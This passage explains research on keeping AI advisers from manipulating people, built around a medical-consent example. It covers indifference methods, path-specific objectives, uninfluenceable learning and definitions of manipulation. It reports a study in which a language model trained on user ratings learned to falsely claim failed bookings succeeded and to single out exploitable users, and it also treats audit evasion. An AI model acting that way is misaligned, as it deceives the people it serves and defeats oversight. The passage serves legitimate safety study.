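As before, an operation is worth 10, going without it is worth 4, and there are three types of patient:

| Type of patient | Share | If told of the risk | If not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees either way | 60% | Operation | Operation |
| Agrees only if not told | 30% | No operation | Operation |
| Never agrees | 10% | No operation | No operation |

For patients who always agree or never agree, honesty would have changed what they knew but not whether they had the operation. We could compare the history of a patient in the middle row with either of these:

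- "told and operated on", which has the same result
- "told and declined", which is what would have happened

Suppose concealment lowers the value of an operation from 10 to 5. It leaves the patient 5 points worse off than if she had been told and had the operation, but 1 point better off than if she had been told and declined, which is worth 4.

Both comparisons are reasonable. "Told and operated on" isolates what is wrong with how she came to have the operation, which is what reviewers judge when they compare matched records. "Told and declined" measures the difference concealment made to her. But a learner that used only "told and declined" would conclude that concealment benefits these patients, and might look for more such patients.

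It is hard to imagine this patient being told the risk and still having the operation, because she refuses when she knows the risk. We would have to change something else, perhaps by making her braver or the risk smaller, and either change might affect how much good the operation does her.

A formula doesn't remove the choice. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, wanted to make an agent indifferent to some event X, such as a shutdown signal getting through. One method gives each history that contains X the utility of its twin without X:

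U′(history with X) = U(twin without X)

The twin matches the original on every variable except X, so the variables we use to describe histories determine which twin we get. Armstrong had chance events in mind, but we can let X be the adviser's concealment. If the variables include whether the patient had the operation, the twin of a concealed operation is "told and operated on". Concealing then scores 9.4 and telling 7.6, as they did originally, so the adviser conceals. If the variables instead record the patient's type, and her decision follows from her type and what she hears, the twin is "told and declined". Concealing then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, the same as telling.

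### Scoring by what would have happened

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, build this kind of comparison into what an agent maximises. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They don't try to reward the right beliefs, and instead remove the agent's incentive to control beliefs at all:

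1. Choose a default action and work out what the delicate part would be like if the agent took it.
2. For each action the agent could take, calculate the reward as if the agent had taken that action but the delicate part had stayed as it would be under the default.
3. Have the agent take the action with the highest calculated reward.

The objective is path-specific because it leaves out any effect an action has through the delicate part. For the adviser, the delicate part could be what patients believe about the risk, and the default could be telling them. The calculation then uses an agreement rate of 60 percent whatever the adviser does, so telling and concealing both score 7.6 and the adviser no longer has a reason to mislead anyone.

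But the adviser has no reason to be honest either. If leaving out the risk shortens the consultation, and the time saved is worth 0.1, concealing the risk scores 7.7 and the adviser conceals it from everybody. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this kind of problem. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an agent with no wish to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. A patient's knowledge of a risk isn't stable, since the adviser can keep her ignorant just by not mentioning it.

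They found the same limitation in a simulation of a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

The designers have to decide what counts as delicate. In that simulation, the experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it fine to earn loyalty through good service. If the adviser's designers list beliefs about the risk but leave out trust in the adviser, the adviser can still flatter patients into agreeing. Their list has the same role as a list of relevant properties and can have the same gaps.

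The result also depends on the default, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding that part fixed. The patient doesn't know about the risk before the consultation, so if the designers hold her beliefs fixed at that point, the calculation assumes that 90 percent of patients agree, and telling and concealing both score 9.4. The adviser is still indifferent between them, but it will plan everything else for uninformed patients. For example, it might reserve 90 operating slots for every 100 patients, and 30 would go unused if it then told them about the risk.

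A path-specific objective also does nothing about manipulation that has already happened. In another of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. A path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. But if it pushes them in by accident, it takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. It is less desirable in a learner that advises the surgeon, because the learner would treat a misled patient's consent as part of the situation and recommend the operation.

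To calculate the adviser's average score, a hospital only needs to measure how many patients agree when told. Picking the counterpart for a particular patient is harder, because nobody can observe both what she did and what she would have done. With our three types of patient, a third of those who agreed after concealment would have refused if told. But some patients might agree only if told, because they find a frank adviser reassuring. The same agreement rates of 60 and 90 percent would then also fit a population in which 40 percent of those who agreed after concealment would have refused if told. Farquhar and colleagues note that when an agent acts over several steps, experiments can't identify even the average path-specific effect without further assumptions.

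### How large a penalty has to be

Designers could instead leave the adviser's score alone and deduct a fixed penalty whenever it conceals a risk. We saw earlier that this penalty has to exceed 1.8 if an operation is worth 10. If an operation is worth v, it has to exceed 0.3 × (v − 4), because concealment turns 30 percent of cases from refusals into operations:

| Value of an operation | Telling | Concealing | Penalty must exceed |
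|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 19.6 | 27.4 | 7.8 |

A penalty of 2 would keep the adviser honest about the less valuable operation but not about the more valuable one. The threshold also rises if the adviser becomes more persuasive. If concealment got 99 percent of patients to agree to the operation worth 10, the penalty would have to exceed 2.34.

Combining the two methods would be better. Scoring concealment by what would have happened without it removes the gain in both rows of the table, so a penalty of 0.2 is enough to outweigh the 0.1 from a shorter consultation. The designers still need a way to recognise concealment, but they no longer have to guess how much the adviser could gain from it.

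### Wristbands and consent

Another option is to base the reward on what the person would have done if treated honestly. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses a point for asking to see identification. A person checks 1 percent of its decisions at random, and the robot loses another point if that person has to correct one. Half of those attending are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is an adult two times in three. The robot gives wristbands to everyone because that earns 0.99 points per person, while giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50.

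A wristband is supposed to show that someone is an adult, much as consent is supposed to show that a patient accepts the risk. The robot learns to get wristbands onto people who are not adults, and the adviser learns to get consent from patients who do not accept the risk.

In the first remedy, called a policy counterfactual, the robot's reward for serving a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. With this reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

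For the adviser, the reward could depend on whether a patient would have agreed if told. Suppose an operation is worth 10 for patients who would have agreed and w for the 30 percent who would not. Concealing then scores

0.6 × 10 + 0.3w + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4 + 0.3w

which is less than the 7.6 for telling if w is below 4. A patient's refusal is evidence about w. If she prefers to go without the operation once she knows the risk, then in her own judgement the operation is worth less than 4. An adviser that accepts the judgement of informed patients will therefore tell them. But a hospital might think that some of these patients refuse out of needless fear and that the operation is worth 10 to them as well. Concealing would then score 9.4 again, so someone has to decide whose judgement sets w.

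The policy counterfactual also ignores deception that doesn't change a decision. An operation still scores 10 for patients who would have agreed anyway, so an adviser that could recognise them would lose nothing by keeping them ignorant. Many people would say these patients had a right to know.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest making an agent act as though an event it can't control were impossible. The robot could act as though a person always checked identification, even though checks are rare. Its designers would give it the same reward in every case without a check, so that only the cases with a check affect its choices.

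Suppose a hospital does this with random audits. After 1 percent of consultations, a nurse tells the patient about the risk and asks her again, and the adviser loses a point if she changes her mind. In the audited cases, concealing scores 7.6 − 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. An ordinary adviser averages over all its cases, so concealing scores

0.99 × 9.4 + 0.01 × 7.3 = 9.379

and it carries on concealing. If only the audited cases count, it compares 7.3 with 7.6 and tells its patients about the risk. It would do so even if concealment saved time worth 0.1.

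This seems the most practical of the methods, because the hospital can see what informed patients do instead of guessing. It works only if the adviser can't influence who gets an audit or recognise one in advance. The nurse also corrects only what she knows about. If the adviser frightened the patient with stories of people who died without the operation, hearing about the risk afterwards wouldn't undo the fear.

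### Learners that can't steer their own lessons

A value learner can also manipulate the people it learns from. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and then wants whatever the parent says. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose what to want by choosing whom to ask.

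A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. A learner can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black. Normally the program then wants its own side to win, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, there is a 50 percent chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

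Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the learner's actions can't affect, though the learner can still discover them. They show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by asking what it would have concluded if the learner had followed some default policy. For example, people could tell an agent to maximise the reward they would have written down in an hour's time if they hadn't switched it on. The agent could still write down a reward itself, but that wouldn't be evidence of what the people would have written.

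One test used a small grid world where an agent can walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". As long as it doesn't ask, it gives each career equal weight, so it goes straight for the money. It expects a reward of 4.9 but gets −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent that uses what the mother would have said gets 0.9 without asking her.

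An uninfluenceable medical adviser would learn from the verdicts its reviewers would have given on the full record, so it would gain nothing by writing them misleading summaries. But if it has concluded from honest reviewers that an operation is worth 10 however it came about, it will still conceal risks from patients.

This protection also makes mistakes harder to fix. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers must settle much in advance. There may also be nothing definite to learn at the start. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter argues that people's preferences about the long-term future don't yet exist in enough detail to act on, and form only as people reflect. Another replies that those values must already be implicit in how people's brains work, since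 otherwise there would be no reason to care what people conclude when they reflect.

Armstrong proposes a different solution for agents that switch from one utility function, u, to another, v. When the agent switches, it receives a correction equal to the utility it expected under u minus the utility it expects under v. If the adviser expects 9.4 under its present values and 7.6 under the ones its reviewers are about to give it, the correction is 1.8. The adviser then gains nothing by hurrying or delaying the reviewers. But an indifferent adviser also has no reason to protect the reviewers' ability to change its values, and might dismantle the mechanism for changing them if it needed the parts.

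### What counts as manipulation

All these methods need someone to decide which histories are manipulated. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) organise existing definitions around four features: the system has an incentive to influence people, it intends to do so, the influence is covert, and it does harm. They find no agreed definition, and each feature causes difficulties.

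Some philosophical accounts of manipulation focus on the manipulator. Carroll and colleagues cite Susser and co-authors, who require the influence to be intentional and covert, and Baron, who thinks it is enough for the manipulator to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. Other accounts focus on how the influence works, and whether it tricks people or bypasses their reason.

An adviser that conceals a risk to win agreement is a manipulator on both kinds of account. An adviser with a path-specific objective might conceal the same risk just to save time. It doesn't aim to change anyone's mind, so it wouldn't count as a manipulator under Susser's definition, though it might under Baron's. The two advisers seem much more alike if we look at the process, because in both cases the patient decides without knowing about an important risk.

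Under these accounts, the learner therefore needs different information, none of which is in a consent form. Separating histories by intention requires evidence of why the adviser kept quiet, while separating them by process requires evidence of what the patient understood when she decided.

Covertness helps separate manipulation from persuasion. According to Carroll and colleagues, people are being persuaded if they know that someone is influencing them and agree to it. This applies to the patient who asks not to hear about risks, since she knows the adviser is leaving something out. But it isn't clear how much people have to know. A patient may know that the adviser favours operations without knowing that it leaves the risks out of its explanations. An adviser can also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by telling them about recent plane crashes to keep them from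 flying.

The same problem with counterparts arises for harm. Richens and co-authors, in a definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, hold that an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. Suppose again that a concealed operation is worth 5, an honest one 10, and no operation 4. By this definition, concealment harmed the patients who would have agreed anyway, because they would otherwise have had an honest operation. It didn't harm the patients who had an operation they would have refused, because they would otherwise have had none.

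We could avoid this result by dropping the assumption that a concealed operation is worth 5 to everyone. If it is worth less than 4 to a patient who would have refused, concealment harms her too. But then the learner must determine what the operation is worth to her before it can use the definition.

### When nothing is left over

Manipulation may change what the result is, whereas so far we have treated concealment as something added to a result that would otherwise be the same. Someone who secretly moves a piece during a chess game and then checkmates the opponent hasn't won, because winning means checkmating the opponent within the rules. Similarly, we might say that a patient who doesn't know about a serious risk hasn't consented. The honest and dishonest histories would then have no consent in common, so it would make no sense to ask how much the concealment reduces its value.

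This view is plausible for things partly defined by how they come about, such as consent, approval and trust, but less so for the physical effects of surgery. A repaired knee bends just as well after a dishonest consultation, and a learner that ignored this would discard what it had learned from honest cases about whether the operation works. The learner could instead treat physical recovery as a property that honest and dishonest cases share, and treat "informed consent" and "agreement without knowing the risk" as separate properties, without assuming that one is a damaged version of the other.

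On this view, the designers can describe what happened to the patient without choosing a counterpart, though they still need one to work out what difference the adviser made. The learner also has to learn the value of uninformed agreement directly, since it can't get that value by subtracting something from the value of consent.

### When people's preferences change

Manipulation can also change the judgement we would use to evaluate it. Suppose a patient wants to hear about every risk. The adviser hides one, the operation goes well, and afterwards she says she is glad nobody worried her. We could judge the adviser's act by what she wanted before the operation, what she thinks now, or what she would have thought after an honest consultation.

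*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a decision process in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the scoring favors converting him.

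They compare eight ways to score such histories and find that all of them either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. These are five of them:

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI may gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any change succeeds if the person ends up endorsing it |
| The person's at the start | The AI may prevent later changes of mind, or make the person miserable |
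| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better preferences, and undesirable influence is still possible |
| Every version of the person | The AI may be allowed to do nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why initial preferences aren't enough. In it, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this wish encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. If the AI still follows his original wish, it will keep pushing him to write.

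Under the rule in the last row, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The rule also depends heavily on what inaction means. For a system that recommends videos, it might mean recommending nothing. If the medical adviser's inaction means saying nothing, then staying silent about the risk would count as no influence, while telling patients the truth would count as influencing them. A better baseline is what would have happened if the hospital had never installed the adviser, but only if the doctor who would have done the job instead was honest.

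Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which the influence looks desirable. For example, the AI might get Bob to take up a sport he expects to hate but will come to love. A learner can't determine from the numbers alone which version of Bob to trust, so it needs some information about how his preferences changed.

### Learning from the people being manipulated

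Developers who train a chatbot on its users' approval rely on judgements that the chatbot can influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences, much as the medical adviser leaves out the risk.

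The users in the smoking task gave better ratings if they went ahead, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. But they think a few people may behave this way, so in a therapy task they made only some of the users easy to exploit. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everyone else.

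Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model in these experiments is old and weak, but a better one would still have an incentive to seek good ratings.

Here too, it might help to ask what rating the user would have given if they had seen the booking fail. Developers could find out by showing some users the tool's output before asking for a rating, which is the same idea as the nurse's audit. This would work less well in the therapy task, because a user who depends on the chatbot might approve of its advice even after seeing everything it did.

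Developers who look for large changes in what people believe or do could miss manipulation that affects few people. If an adviser misleads 2 percent of its patients, and this raises agreement among them by 30 percentage points, overall agreement rises by only 0.6 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show that the size of a change can point to the wrong conversation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view:

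| | Covert, over eight weeks | Open, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The covert arguments were also much rarer and shorter than the open ones. Four in ten people in the covert group received none, and sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even among people who received covert arguments, the estimated change in attitudes was only 0.068 standard deviations. The experiment therefore shows that covert persuasion of this kind achieved little in ordinary use, but not that hiding an argument makes it weaker.

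A learner that measured manipulation by how far people's opinions moved would give the open conversation a high score and the covert campaign a very low one. Yet the covert campaign fits the usual definitions of manipulation much better. People rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, so they could discount what it said.

The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose one adviser explains the risk, takes time to answer patients' questions and raises agreement from 60 to 85 percent. Another leaves out a rare complication and raises it from 60 to 61 percent, so the honest adviser has changed 25 times as many decisions.
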